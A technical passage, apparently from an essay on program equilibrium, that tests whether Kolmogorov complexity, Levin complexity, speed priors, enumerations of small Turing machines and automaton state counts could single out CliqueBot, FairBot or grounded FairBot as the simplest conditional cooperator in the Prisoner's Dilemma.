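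We could insist that renamings also preserve length. In the 2019 paper, Müller considers renamings that keep the length of every string and rename the start of a string the same way whatever bits follow. He proves that these renamings leave the set of all algorithmic probabilities unchanged, because renaming a universal machine's outputs in this way gives another universal machine. They can also turn any string into any other of the same length, so if we average over a set closed under all of them, strings of equal length have equal probability. In King's JavaScript contest, `r=c==s` would then tie with `r=s==c` and also with `r=0;;;`, which always defects. The average could distinguish texts only by their length in the contest's own language, which the designers already knew.

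The most promising version of the reply would penalize each renaming by the length of its description. A renaming that takes *k* bits to describe can change a string's complexity by only about *k* bits. But for programs this short, a short renaming is enough to reverse their order, just as a slightly contrived machine was. For example, a compression table could swap a single unused character with everything after `r=` in the JavaScript version of grounded FairBot. This table, with one entry of 36 characters, shortens grounded FairBot from 38 characters to 3, while CliqueBot keeps its 6. Measuring the length of a renaming's description also requires a reference machine.

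In his own theory, Müller accepts that the machine is arbitrary and keeps only the predictions that hold for every universal machine once there is enough data. The designers can't do the same, because whether CliqueBot or grounded FairBot is simpler depends on the machine, and the designers have no further data to wait for.

### Counting what small machines print

If we can't average over all machines, we can still ask whether the machines people actually use agree with one another. Jean-Paul Delahaye and Hector Zenil began to test this in the 2000s, starting with *On the Kolmogorov-Chaitin Complexity for short sequences* (2007), which raised the prospect of a definition "independent of any constant". They run many small machines, count how often each short string appears, and treat common strings as simple.

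The justification is the coding theorem, which relates how often a machine prints a string to the length of its shortest program:

K(s) = −log₂ P(s), up to a constant.

The shortest program for s contributes 2^(−K(s)) to the probability of s by itself, so a string with a short program must be relatively probable. The converse is surprising. As *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) points out, a string might have been probable because it had many long programs and no short one. To exclude this, we can write a decoder that estimates the probabilities ever more closely and gives shorter code words to more probable strings. The decoder followed by a string's code word is then a program for that string, and its length is about −log₂ P(s) bits plus the fixed length of the decoder. *A Geometric Coding Theorem* (2026) calls the connection "miraculous", but algorithmic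 probability in that paper still depends on the machine, up to a constant.

Delahaye and Zenil (2011), in *Numerical Evaluation of Algorithmic Complexity for Short Strings*, acknowledge that the coding theorem reintroduces a constant, but argue that it is the same for all strings and so shouldn't affect their order. However, the theorem only guarantees that K(s) and −log₂ P(s) differ by at most a fixed amount. The difference can vary from one string to the next, so the true order of two strings with close estimates may be the reverse of the estimated one.

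### How well the rankings agree

Delahaye and Zenil (2008) made the earliest detailed comparison, in *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity*. They used the 4,096 Turing machines with two states and two symbols, and the 256 elementary cellular automata. Each automaton is a row of cells that all change at once, each according to its own value and those of its two neighbours. For longer strings they ran larger samples of both kinds, up to nearly all the machines and automata at 12 bits. They grouped each string with its reversal and the versions with zeros and ones exchanged, then compared how the two models ranked these groups.

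The table gives their rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The third column, which is not in the paper, gives the total number of classes at each length.

| String length | Classes compared | Classes that exist | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 9 | 10 | 0.78 |
| 6 | 15 | 20 | 0.44 |
| 7 | 14 | 36 | 0.66 |
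| 8 | 12 | 72 | 0.67 |
| 9 | 12 | 136 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 12 | 272 | 0.80 |
| 11 | 11 | 528 | 0.79 |
| 12 | 11 | 1,056 | 0.80 |

The correlations are too high to be due to chance, except at lengths 2 and 3, where there are too few classes to tell. The frequencies agree more closely than the ranks, with correlations above 0.9 at every length except 3. But at length 12 the comparison covers about 1% of the classes. At length 6 it covers three quarters of them, and the rank correlation is only 0.44.

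Delahaye and Zenil conjectured that as the experiments grow, the rankings from both models will converge to a single limit. They proposed calling a model of computation natural if it preserves the order of strings in that limit. This would give the designers the kind of standard they need, but the paper does not prove the conjectures. The definition would also depend on which models we start from. If we renamed all the outputs of the same Turing machines and automata in the same way, their rankings would agree just as well but converge to a different limit.

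Later experiments used more models of computation and more machines. *On the Algorithmic Nature of the World* (Zenil and Delahaye, 2009) sampled 2,000 Turing machines with three states, 2,000 cellular automata from a larger family, and 2,000 Post tag systems, which repeatedly delete symbols from the front of a string and add others at the end. Zenil and Delahaye counted strings of 4 to 7 bits, compared the results with data from DNA, images and computer files, and reported statistical correlations. Tag systems have no standard numbering, so the researchers had to generate the rules at random, within limits they set.

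In the 2011 paper, Delahaye and Zenil ran all 11,019,960,576 Turing machines with four states and two symbols, which took about nine days. Other researchers had already proved that a machine of this size never halts on a blank tape if it is still running after 107 steps, so Delahaye and Zenil could stop each run at that point. The machines produced every string of up to 8 bits.

Soler-Toscano, Zenil and colleagues (2012), in *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines*, extended this to the roughly 26.6 trillion machines with five states. They used symmetries to avoid running most of them, and stopped each run after 500 steps. In a sample of 12.3 billion machines run for up to 5,000 steps, only 50 halted after step 500, so the cutoff probably makes little difference. The full set produced 99,608 different strings, including every string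 of up to 11 bits and all but two of the 12-bit strings.

Soler-Toscano and colleagues compared the two enumerations on the 1,832 strings that the four-state machines had produced. The rank correlation was 0.93, the four-state frequencies accounted for 99.23% of the variation in the five-state ones, and the estimated complexities differed by at most about 5 bits. The two sets of machines overlap, because a four-state machine is also a five-state machine that never uses its fifth state. Soler-Toscano and colleagues correctly point out that the four-state machines are a negligible part of the larger set. But both sets use the same kind of table and tape, so the comparison tests whether the results depend on the size of the machines, not whether they depend on the model of computation.

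A difference of 5 bits is also large for strings this short. In the five-state data, the estimated complexity of strings of up to three bits ranges from 2.5 bits for 0 to 5.5 bits for 101. Even with the same kind of machine, some pairs of strings, such as 000100 and 101001, swap order between the two enumerations.

Completely different models of computation give different results for even simpler strings. Zenil, Badillo and colleagues (2017), in *Coding-theorem Like Behaviour and Emergence of the Universal Distribution*, also studied weaker kinds of computation, including finite-state transducers, which turn an input into an output with a fixed amount of memory, and context-free grammars, which are sets of rules for building strings. The table combines their figures with the five-state results of Soler-Toscano and colleagues.

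| | 0 | 00 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Five-state Turing machines that print it** | 17.5% | 10.0% | 2.4% |
| **Transducer descriptions of 18 bits that produce it** | 1.8% | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| **Grammars that can generate it, out of 40,000** | 12.8% | 13.0% | 13.8% |

The simplest of the three strings is 0 for the Turing machines, 00 for the transducers and 000 for the grammars. Zenil and colleagues note that their grammars produce too many trivial long strings and suggest correcting for length. Neither transducers nor grammars are universal, so a defender of the method could exclude them. But a correction for length would need some basis, and the designers want to compare programs of different lengths.

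Zenil and colleagues report that, overall, models resemble Turing machines more closely as they become more powerful. Part of this trend is built into the experiment, because some of the weaker models are four-state Turing machines with a time limit, and at a limit of 107 steps they are equivalent to four-state machines without one. Models that never halt began to diverge from the halting Turing machines as the models grew. Zenil and colleagues list the effect of how the machines are enumerated as an open question, and compare choosing an enumeration to choosing a programming language.

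Chaitin, whom Soler-Toscano and colleagues quote, concluded from this work that most reasonable formalisms give consistent results for short strings, and that the choice of machine matters less in practice than people had feared. This doesn't contradict Müller's theorems, since Chaitin is talking about formalisms that people find reasonable, and these have much in common. Turing machines, cellular automata and tag systems all apply short tables of local rules to rows of symbols, so it is not surprising that they all produce repetitive strings easily. Renaming the symbols in a string can also leave its complexity unchanged. *Algorithmic complexity for psychology* (2014), which extends the method to alphabets of up to nine symbols, notes that strings such as 11233 and 22311 always get the same complexity, because the machines are defined to treat all symbols alike.

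### What an enumeration of cooperators would require

The experiments with five-state machines thoroughly cover only strings of up to 12 bits, while tournament programs are much longer. CliqueBot in King's contest, for example, has six characters, or 48 bits. The experiments also count what machines print when they start from a blank tape, but a conditional cooperator is defined by how the single bit it prints depends on the opponent's text.

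Frequency would also be a misleading guide for CliqueBots, because different versions defect against each other. Adding up the probabilities of programs that print the same string makes sense, since the result is the same whichever program ran. Adding up the 650 equally short versions of the Scheme CliqueBot makes CliqueBot look 650 times as common as any one version, but having so many versions makes it a poor choice for two designers who can't communicate.

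An enumeration of small conditional cooperators would therefore need a new design. We sketch one here, but it is not a published proposal. We would first have to choose a code for writing a machine's table as text that other machines can read from their tapes. Any such code is a choice among renamings, so we would have to repeat the experiment with several codes. We would also need a rule for reading a move from the tape, and random bits for grounded FairBot.

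Next, every machine would have to read every other. There are 7,529,536 Turing machines with three states and two symbols, so this would take about 57 trillion runs, roughly twice the number of machines in the five-state enumeration. Four states would require about 10^20 runs. The shortcuts that made the five-state enumeration manageable would mostly fail. A machine's mirror image prints the reversed string when the tape is blank, but it reads any text on the tape backwards. The limit of 107 steps for four-state machines also holds only for blank tapes, because a machine can run longer on a longer text.

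The search would then have to find machines that cooperate with their own text and defect against every machine that defects against them. A larger machine might still exploit a candidate that passes this test within the enumeration, so someone would have to prove that each candidate is safe against all opponents, and no general method exists for that.

There may be no conditional cooperators among machines this small. Grounded FairBot has to be able to run any opponent, so its machine must be universal unless the interface supplies an interpreter. The two-symbol universal machine mentioned earlier has 15 states, and there are about 6 × 10^53 machines of that size. A more realistic experiment would use a richer language, with a built-in interpreter and a command for reading one's own source, and count the cooperators that are a few dozen bits long. To test whether the result depended on those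 commands, we would have to repeat the experiment with other commands, chosen by people who didn't know which program their choices would favor.

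## Charging for running time

Program length doesn't reflect how long a program runs. In a language with a built-in proof checker, FairBot takes only a few lines of code, so it counts as simple even though it would search for longer than the age of the universe. Filan suggested that a good program equilibrium should also be quick to compute, and Oesterheld agreed. Leonid Levin's measure of complexity adds a penalty for running time to the program's length and, unlike Kolmogorov complexity, is computable. But the time penalty, like program length, depends on the machine, and in a program game it also depends on the opponent.

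### Levin complexity and the search behind it

The **Levin complexity** of a string x is

Kt(x) = min { |p| + log₂ t(p) : p prints x },

where t(p) is the number of steps that p takes to print x. Doubling the running time costs as much as adding one bit to the program. A 10-bit program that takes 8 steps costs 13 bits, and so does a 12-bit program that takes 2 steps.

The logarithm comes from a search through all programs at once, which *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) describes as a series of phases. In phase i, every program p of at most i bits runs for 2^(i−|p|) steps. In phase 13, for example, a 10-bit program runs for 8 steps and a 12-bit program for 2. So a program finishes in phase i exactly when its length plus the logarithm of its running time is at most i. Phase i takes i × 2^i steps, and the first k phases together take 2^(k+1)(k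 − 1) + 2. The search therefore finds any program for which this sum is 13 within 196,610 steps.

A program that never halts can't stall this search, because it runs for only a fixed number of steps in each phase. If x first appears in phase i, its Levin complexity is greater than i − 1 and at most i, and we can find the exact value by comparing the programs that printed x in that phase.

The designers can't use the search in this way. It works for strings because we can easily check whether a program has printed x, but no algorithm can recognize a conditional cooperator. A time limit wouldn't change that, since the program *r* in the earlier proof is fast.

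### Two speed priors

Solomonoff's predictor gives a program p the weight 2^(−|p|), however slowly it runs. In 2002 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the **speed prior**, which favours strings that some program can compute both briefly and quickly. It imagines choosing phase i of the search with probability 2^(−i) and then choosing a program by tossing coins. Length therefore counts twice, because a longer program finishes in a later phase and also takes more coin tosses. Filan and colleagues show that, up to a constant factor, the result is

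S_Fast(x) = the sum of 2^(−2|p|) / t(p) over all programs p that print x.

They propose a variant that counts length only once:

S_Kt(x) = the sum of 2^(−|p|) / t(p) over the same programs.

Adding one bit to a program's length reduces its weight as much as doubling its running time in S_Kt, but as much as quadrupling it in S_Fast. So which of two programs counts as simpler can depend on which prior is used. Suppose one program has 100 bits and takes 2^30 steps, and another has 120 bits and takes 2^5 steps. Their total penalties are 130 and 125 bits under S_Kt, which makes the second simpler, but 230 and 245 bits under S_Fast, which makes the first simpler.

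Both deserve to be called speed priors, because strings that no program can compute within t steps get a total probability of at most about 1/t, and for long sequences only the fastest programs matter. If a deterministic rule generates a sequence in polynomial time, a predictor based on either prior makes at most logarithmically many errors. For sequences with a random element, Filan and colleagues prove a similar bound only for S_Kt and suspect that none holds for S_Fast. But their algorithm for approximating S_Kt takes doubly exponential time, while the one for S_Fast takes exponential time.

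Neither prior can be computed in polynomial time. If one could, Putnam's construction would produce, also in polynomial time, a sequence that the predictor got wrong at every step. But the predictor should make few errors on any sequence computable in polynomial time.

These results hardly depend on the reference machine, but only because they concern long sequences. Filan and colleagues fix one universal machine and assume it can simulate others with polynomial overhead. Their bounds include constants that depend on the sequence, and these constants matter for the designers' short programs.

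### The same program on another machine

To run a program from machine U on machine V, we need an interpreter, whose length is the translation constant in the invariance theorem. Levin complexity keeps this constant and adds another cost, because the interpreter also takes time. If it needs T(t) steps to imitate t steps of U, and its length is c, then

Kt_V(x) ≤ |p| + c + log₂ T(t),

where p is the cheapest program for x on U and t is its running time there. The table shows how much T can add to the time term.

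| Steps on V for t steps on U | Extra bits | At t = 1,000 | At t = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10t | log₂ 10 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| t log₂ t | log₂ log₂ t | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| t² | log₂ t | 10.0 | 19.9 |

An overhead of t log t adds little to the time term, but a quadratic overhead doubles it, and the polynomial overhead that Filan and colleagues allow could increase it even more.

The time term can reverse a ranking when the reference machine changes, even if the programs keep their exact texts. Suppose one program has 100 bits and takes 2^20 steps on U, and another has 115 bits and takes 2^8 steps. Adding the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps to the length gives totals of 120 and 123 bits. If V runs the same texts but takes the square of the number of steps, the totals become 140 and 131 bits, so the second program now has the lower total.

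*Additively efficient universal computers* (Dewey, 2014) looks for machines that would avoid this problem. A computer is additively efficient if it can imitate any other computer in some collection with only a fixed number of extra steps, whatever the input. The idea comes from the physicist David Deutsch. A machine could build a copy of another computer and give it the input, instead of interpreting the other computer's program step by step. Building the copy takes a fixed amount of time, and from then on the copy runs at its own speed.

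Dewey proves that two conditions are enough for such machines to exist. A run must cost no more than its parts combined, and some machine must be able to build every other computer in the collection and pass it the input at a cost that doesn't depend on the input. Dewey builds an example from Marvin Minsky's universal Turing machine with 4 symbols and 7 states. A program on this machine writes the program to be imitated onto the tape, then lets the machine start there as normal.

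With machines like these, the time term would hardly change for long computations. If construction takes a million steps, a run of a billion steps becomes 0.1% longer, which adds about 0.001 bits. But a run of 100 steps becomes 10,001 times as long, which adds 13.3 bits. Dewey's machines therefore bound the difference in the time term by a constant, as the invariance theorem does for length. That bound is reassuring for large objects but useless for small ones such as CliqueBot, whose comparison takes perhaps a hundred steps.

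The guarantee also holds only within what Dewey calls a setting, meaning one collection of computers in one world with one way of measuring cost. It doesn't cover comparisons between a Turing machine and a cellular automaton in a different world, so the designers would still have to agree on the setting. For physical computers, Dewey offers only plausibility arguments, such as the possibility of a general-purpose nanofactory, and says that no present-day computer is flexible enough to qualify.

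### Which opponent should the clock run against?

A program that prints a string has a single running time, but a cooperator's running time depends on what it reads, so we have to choose an opponent before we can apply Levin's measure. This extension of the measure to strategies, and the calculations based on it, are illustrations, not published results.

One option is to charge for the worst-case running time over all opponents whose texts have n characters. CliqueBot does well here, since it never compares more characters than its own text contains. FairBot's worst case is also bounded, because its list of candidate proofs is finite. But grounded FairBot runs its opponent, which may take a very long time to answer. The longest time that a halting program of n characters can take grows faster than any computable function of n, so grounded FairBot's worst case has no computable bound.

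Averaging over opponents doesn't solve this. Suppose we generate opponents by tossing coins, so that each n-bit opponent has probability 2^(−n), and count only those that halt. For every large n, some of them run for more than 2^(2^n) steps. The logarithm of that time is over 2^n, so each such opponent adds more than 1 to the average logarithm. The average is therefore infinite even if we take logarithms first. A different distribution could make it finite, but the designers would have to agree on one.

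That leaves self-play, in which the opponent is the program's own copy:

min { |p| + log₂ t(p, p) : p is a conditional cooperator },

where t(p, p) is the time that p takes to read its own text and answer. This is finite for all three programs, at least on average and in a suitable language. It also describes the match that the designers hope for.

Running time measured in self-play is easy to game. FairBot can first check whether the opponent's text equals its own and search for a proof only if it doesn't. In King's JavaScript, the check `c==s||` adds six characters, or 48 bits, and replaces the search with one comparison in self-play. In the interview, Filan suggested a similar opening check for grounded FairBot, to save time. The check makes FairBot look fast only because the measure leaves out the matches where FairBot would be useful, which are those against opponents with different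 text.

### Running times of the three programs

To cooperate with its copy, CliqueBot has to compare every character of its text. If each comparison takes one step, the time charge is log₂ 114 = 6.8 bits for the 114-character Scheme version and 2.6 bits for the six-character version for King's contest. The Scheme version also has to rebuild its text first, which would raise its charge by a few bits. Because the charge is logarithmic, doubling the length of the text adds only one bit, so the charge stays small next to CliqueBot's length.

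In self-play, Grounded FairBot makes 1/ε calls on average, so at ε = 0.01 it makes 100 calls and the charge is log₂ 100 = 6.6 bits. Averaging the logarithm instead of taking the logarithm of the average gives about 5.8 bits. Filan thought it wasteful that a smaller ε makes the programs call each other more times without gaining any information. Oesterheld basically agreed, but pointed out that a clever compiler could recognize the pattern and pick the depth of the chain at random, without making the calls. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the chain always ends in cooperation, the compiler could just return "cooperate", which would remove the charge for the 100 calls without changing either program's text.

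The charge can also become far larger. It stays at 1/ε calls only if the language runs the opponent directly. Suppose instead that each copy carries its own interpreter, which takes s steps for every step of the program it runs. The first copy interprets the second, whose interpreter runs the third, and so on, so the slowdown multiplies at every level. If one level takes a steps on its own, the average total is

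a × (1 + s(1 − ε) + s²(1 − ε)² + …),

which is infinite when s(1 − ε) is 1 or more. The two copies are in equilibrium only if ε is at most 2/3, so any interpreter that slows programs down by a factor of 3 or more makes the average time infinite. The chain still ends with probability 1, and the average of the logarithm is finite. With a tenfold slowdown and ε = 0.01, though, that average is about 330 bits instead of 5.8.

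Simulating several opponents leads to a similar explosion. In a three-player game, a program might simulate both of the others, but Oesterheld explained to Filan that new simulations then start faster than old ones halt. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer solve this by giving every simulation the same sequence of random numbers, so that they all stop at the same depth. With two simulations per call, reaching depth 20 still takes about a million calls, unless the program saves and reuses results.

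FairBot has by far the largest charge. If it checks every text of up to k symbols from an alphabet of b symbols, it must check about b^k candidates, which adds k log₂ b bits. For k = 1,000 and b = 64, that is 6,000 bits, before counting the time to check each candidate. Mennen's contest allowed ten seconds per match. In that time, a computer that checked 10^18 candidates a second could cover all texts of up to 10 symbols from the same alphabet.

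Brute force probably overstates the time needed, because useful proofs have a lot of structure. If a 300-bit program can print the required proof in 1,024 steps, the phased search would reach that program in phase 310, after about 2^319 steps in all. So a FairBot that tries the phased search first and falls back on the full list has a time charge of about 319 bits in self-play, and it gives the same answers as before. Filan contrasted grounded FairBot, which slows down as ε shrinks, with proof-based programs, which need only the time it takes to prove Löb's theorem. That comparison leaves out the time spent finding the proof, so it suits only programs that have roughly the right proof built in.

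### How much weight should time get?

Levin's measure gives one bit of length the same weight as one doubling of time, but the designers can choose a different weighting. Let a program's score be |p| + w log₂ t, where w is the weight on time. S_Kt corresponds to w = 1 and S_Fast to w = 1/2, since S_Fast uses 2|p| + log₂ t. The score depends only on length as w approaches 0 and only on speed when w is very large.

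The variant of King's interface with the command `o()`, which runs the opponent, is a good test because CliqueBot and grounded FairBot are close in length there. CliqueBot takes 26 characters, or 208 bits, and grounded FairBot takes 23 to 25 characters, depending on how many ε needs (`.1`, `.01`, `.001` or `1e-4`). We count one step for each character CliqueBot compares and one for each call grounded FairBot makes, so CliqueBot's time term is 4.7 bits.

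| ε | Length of grounded FairBot | Its time term | CliqueBot is cheaper if w is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 184 bits | 3.3 bits | never |
| 0.01 | 192 bits | 6.6 bits | 8.2 |
| 0.001 | 200 bits | 10.0 bits | 1.5 |
| 0.0001 | 200 bits | 13.3 bits | 0.93 |

In the last row, the two speed priors give different winners. At w = 1, CliqueBot comes to 212.7 bits and grounded FairBot to 213.3, so CliqueBot wins, but at w = 1/2 grounded FairBot wins. The table also depends on what counts as a step. If each call takes ten steps instead of one, the threshold in the second row falls from 8.2 to 3.0, and the first row gets a threshold of 12.3.

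Suppose the language had a command `p` that searched for a proof of the opponent's cooperation, so that FairBot was just `r=p(1e3)`. At 64 bits, FairBot would be by far the shortest of the three. With brute-force search, it would still lose to CliqueBot unless w, the weight on running time, was below 0.024. But a language designer who can add a search command can also declare that it takes one step. FairBot would then have the lowest total, beating CliqueBot at any weight up to about 30, even if we added 9.5 bits for a few hundred steps of setup.

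Charging for time breaks some ties. Versions of grounded FairBot with `.1`, `.2` and so on up to `.6` are equally long, and the charge favors `.6` because it makes the fewest calls. But DefectBot exploits that version most, averaging a payoff of 2.8. The designers would need to include an upper limit on ε in their definition of a conditional cooperator, and that limit would then determine which version wins. The most important ties remain, because `r=c==s` and `r=s==c` are equally long and equally fast.

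### How long must FairBot's proofs be?

The 1,000-symbol limit on FairBot's search was only an example. If the limit is too low, FairBot finds no proof that its copy cooperates, so it defects and isn't a conditional cooperator. Duclaux and colleagues call the bounded FairBot DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation") and have formalized it in Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. They prove that two copies cooperate whenever the limit k is above some threshold, but their proof doesn't compute the threshold.

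The budget has a lower limit because, in their system, a proof is at least as long as the sentence it proves, and that sentence has to name both programs. If the sentence took 100 symbols from a 64-letter alphabet, the running-time charge for brute-force search would already be 600 bits. The proof of cooperation suggests much larger budgets. It relies on the system's ability to verify its own proofs, and Duclaux and colleagues bound the length of the verification by a polynomial of degree 16. The argument applies this bound to proofs whose length is some power of log k. As an illustration, even if that power were only 1, k would have to exceed (log₂ k)^16, which holds for good only once k reaches about 2^108. Much smaller budgets may work in practice, but nobody has shown which ones.

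Every symbol in a formula is counted at each step of the proof where the formula appears, so a formula carried through ten steps counts ten times. In another system it might count only once, and the same k would then allow different proofs.

Two designers don't need to choose the same k, since Oesterheld confirmed to Filan that the two limits only have to be long enough. A charge for time works against this advantage because, at 6 bits per symbol, it favors the smallest k that lets FairBot cooperate with its own copy. That k might be too small for the extra reasoning that a differently written partner requires.

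Some outcomes don't depend on the budget. FairBot defects against DefectBot at every k, because a sound system can't prove the false statement that DefectBot cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues also settle an open problem about CupodBot, which is FairBot with the two moves exchanged. It cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. Exchanging the moves throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length, so when FairBot and CupodBot play each other with the same budget, their searches succeed or fail together and they make opposite moves. FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so FairBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

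Other outcomes depend on how long it takes to prove that a search has failed. When a search of budget k fails, there may be no proof of its failure within the same budget. Duclaux and colleagues show this with a program that searches for a proof that it defects against itself, cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If it found a proof, it would cooperate, and the system would have proved something false. So the search fails and the program defects, but there is no proof within the budget that it defects.

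This matters for PrudentBot, the stricter program that defects against CooperateBot. In its bounded form, it cooperates if it can prove within k symbols that the opponent cooperates with it and defects against DefectBot. When it meets its copy, it has to prove that the copy defects against DefectBot, which is true only because the copy's search fails. The two copies cooperate if a proof of that failure fits within k symbols, and defect otherwise. The outcome is connected to the open question of how many symbols the proof system needs to prove that it has no contradiction of length n or less. Logicians know that the proof must have at least n^c symbols for some c > 0, but not whether about n symbols are enough.

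So we don't know whether bounded PrudentBot is a conditional cooperator, even with a large budget. The original PrudentBot avoids the problem by using a stronger proof system for that part of the search. With a fixed system, a designer can only raise the budget for that part, and at 6 bits per symbol a much longer proof would add many bits to the total. Duclaux and colleagues decide 69 of the 78 pairings among the 12 programs in their main collection. The other 9 depend on questions of this kind.

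### When players pay for computation

So far the penalty for running time has only helped decide which program counts as simplest. It could also reduce players' payoffs. Lance Fortnow's "Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time" discounts payoffs according to how long the programs run. Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass study machine games, in which players choose machines and a machine's complexity can affect its player's payoff.

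Suppose, as an illustration that comes from neither work, that each step reduces a player's payoff by a small amount *c*. If two CliqueBots each take 26 steps, both players get 3 − 26*c*. A player who switches to DefectBot saves 25 steps but gets at most 1 − *c*. Two CliqueBots therefore remain in equilibrium as long as *c* is at most 0.08.

Two FairBots are no longer in equilibrium once there is any charge for running time, however small. A player who faces FairBot can switch to CooperateBot, which takes one step. FairBot proves that CooperateBot cooperates, provided its budget is large enough, and cooperates in return. The player still gets 3 and avoids the charge for the proof search. The same switch works against grounded FairBot, which runs CooperateBot and copies its move. Without the charge, the switch gains nothing. Once one player has switched to CooperateBot, the other does better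 by defecting.

PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot, but it cooperates with a slightly longer program that defects if the opponent's text is DefectBot's and cooperates with every other opponent. This program makes only one short comparison, and PrudentBot can easily prove everything it needs to about the program.

If the charge is tiny, players may not bother to switch programs. At a millionth of a unit per step, a player could save only about 0.0001 units by replacing a grounded FairBot that takes 100 steps. But for a FairBot that searches through 2^319 steps, the charge would far exceed any payoff in the game. CliqueBot avoids these problems because it cooperates only with programs that have a particular text, and no faster program has that text. For the same reason, it defects against a partner who wrote the comparison the other way round.

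## Counting states and transitions in repeated games

Like a penalty on running time, a preference for simpler strategies can break up cooperation. Economists found this in the 1980s in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where players choose small machines that react to past moves. They measured a machine's complexity by counting its internal states, and some also counted the transitions between states. Both measures are reasonable, but a pair of cooperating machines can be in equilibrium under one and not the other.

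### Strategies as finite automata

In the repeated game, the same two players play the Prisoner's Dilemma for infinitely many rounds, and each sees the other's earlier moves. A player's payoff is the long-run average per round, so payoffs in the first few rounds don't affect it. Rubinstein (1986), in *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, requires each player to choose a finite automaton, a machine with a finite set of states whose only memory is its current state. Each state has a move to play and a rule that gives the next state for each possible move by the opponent.

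In the table, C and D name both a state and the move the machine makes in it. Each machine starts in its first listed state.

| Machine | State | Next state if the opponent cooperates | Next state if the opponent defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always defect** | D | D | D |
| **Tit for tat** | C | C | D |
| | D | C | D |
| **Grim trigger** | C | C | D |
| | D | D | D |

Tit for tat and grim trigger differ in one entry of their transition tables. After the opponent defects, tit for tat cooperates again once the opponent does, while grim trigger defects forever.

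Restricting players to finite automata rules out very little by itself. Two machines can repeat any agreed finite sequence of moves, each defecting forever if the other departs from it. This gives a folk theorem much like Tennenholtz's for the payoffs these sequences produce.

### Why players drop an unused punishment

Rubinstein then assumes that players care slightly about complexity. Each prefers the machine with the higher average payoff and, if two machines earn the same, the one with fewer states. He imagines a tiny fee for every state in every round, whether or not the machine uses that state.

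Suppose both players choose grim trigger. They cooperate in every round and get 3 each, and neither machine ever enters state D. The first player can delete that state and still get 3 with a one-state machine that always cooperates. The second player can then switch to always defecting and get 4 instead of 3. The first player's best reply is to defect as well, and both then get 1. The same happens with two copies of tit for tat. Rubinstein compares this to institutions and human abilities that decay when nobody uses them.

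His solution concept, semi-perfect equilibrium, requires that neither player wants to change machines at any point during play. Every state must then keep being used, so players can threaten punishment only through states they need anyway. Rubinstein proves that either both players always defect or the machines settle into a cycle in which exactly one player defects in each round. With the payoffs used here, which are 1 higher than Rubinstein's, the players' average payoffs in such a cycle add up to 4, and each must be above 1.

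In the simplest such cycle, the players take turns defecting and average 2 each; mutual cooperation is not a solution. The first player's machine defects until the opponent cooperates, then cooperates once and starts again. An opponent who refuses to cooperate faces permanent defection and gets 1. The machine uses the same state for this punishment and for the first player's turn to defect, so deleting that state would lower the player's payoff.

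Mutual cooperation returns if the machines have to be optimal only at the start of play. Rubinstein's example is a machine that opens with a defection, and these rules produce the behaviour he describes:

| State | Next state if the opponent cooperates | Next state if the opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **D (start)** | D | C |
| **C** | C | D |

Two copies of the machine defect in the first round and cooperate from then on, for an average payoff of 3. No one-state machine does as well against it. A player who always cooperates leaves it stuck in state D and gets 0, and one who always defects gets 1 and 4 in alternate rounds, for an average of 2.5. Neither player can use fewer states without lowering its payoff, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium. The pair isn't semi-perfect, because each player could drop state D from the second round onwards.

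Rubinstein and Abreu (1988), in *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, work out which payoffs are possible in equilibrium under this weaker requirement. In symmetric games with two moves, all equilibrium payoffs lie on one of the two diagonals of the payoff matrix, and equilibria always exist for payoffs on the main diagonal. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, payoffs on the main diagonal come from mixing mutual cooperation with mutual defection, so the players get equal payoffs between 1 and 3. The unequal payoffs of 1.5 and 3.5, which a pair of programs can achieve in one of Tennenholtz's equilibria, lie on neither diagonal, so even an arbitrarily small preference for fewer states rules them out.

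### Charging for attention to the opponent

Tit for tat, grim trigger and a machine that alternates between C and D all have two states. The alternating machine is simpler in that it never has to monitor the opponent's moves. Banks and Sundaram (1990), in *Repeated games, finite automata, and complexity*, use a measure that takes this into account. Chen (2010), in *Bounded Rationality, Strategy Simplification, and Equilibrium*, describes it as a "transitional" notion of complexity that reflects how much a strategy monitors the opponent and can separate strategies with the same number of states.

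One simple way to charge for monitoring is to draw an arrow from each state to every state that can follow it, and count the arrows. A state that leads to the same place whatever the opponent does has one arrow, and a state whose successor depends on the opponent has two. Suppose players care first about payoffs, then about states, and only then about arrows. Even this third-place preference eliminates every equilibrium except permanent mutual defection. The proof here is an illustration, but it rests on a lemma by Rubinstein and Abreu that Volij (2001) restates in *In defense of DEFECT*:

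1. Against any machine with *n* states, some best reply also has *n* states and ignores the opponent's moves. The opponent's machine is predictable, so the reply can follow a fixed schedule.
2. In equilibrium, neither machine can therefore have more states than the other. Both have *n*.
3. The reply that ignores the opponent has *n* arrows, the fewest possible with *n* states. A machine that reacts to the opponent anywhere has more, so its owner would replace it.
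4. In equilibrium, then, neither machine reacts to the other. The best reply to a machine that doesn't react is to defect in every round, which takes one state.

For example, the machine that opens with a defection has two states and four arrows. A player facing it could use a machine that defects once and then always cooperates, which has two states and two arrows, and still average 3. If players count only states, the replacement saves nothing, so they have no reason to make it. If they also count arrows, the player switches, and the other player can then always defect and average 4. Counting arrows also breaks the alternating cycle, because its threat depends on monitoring the opponent's moves.

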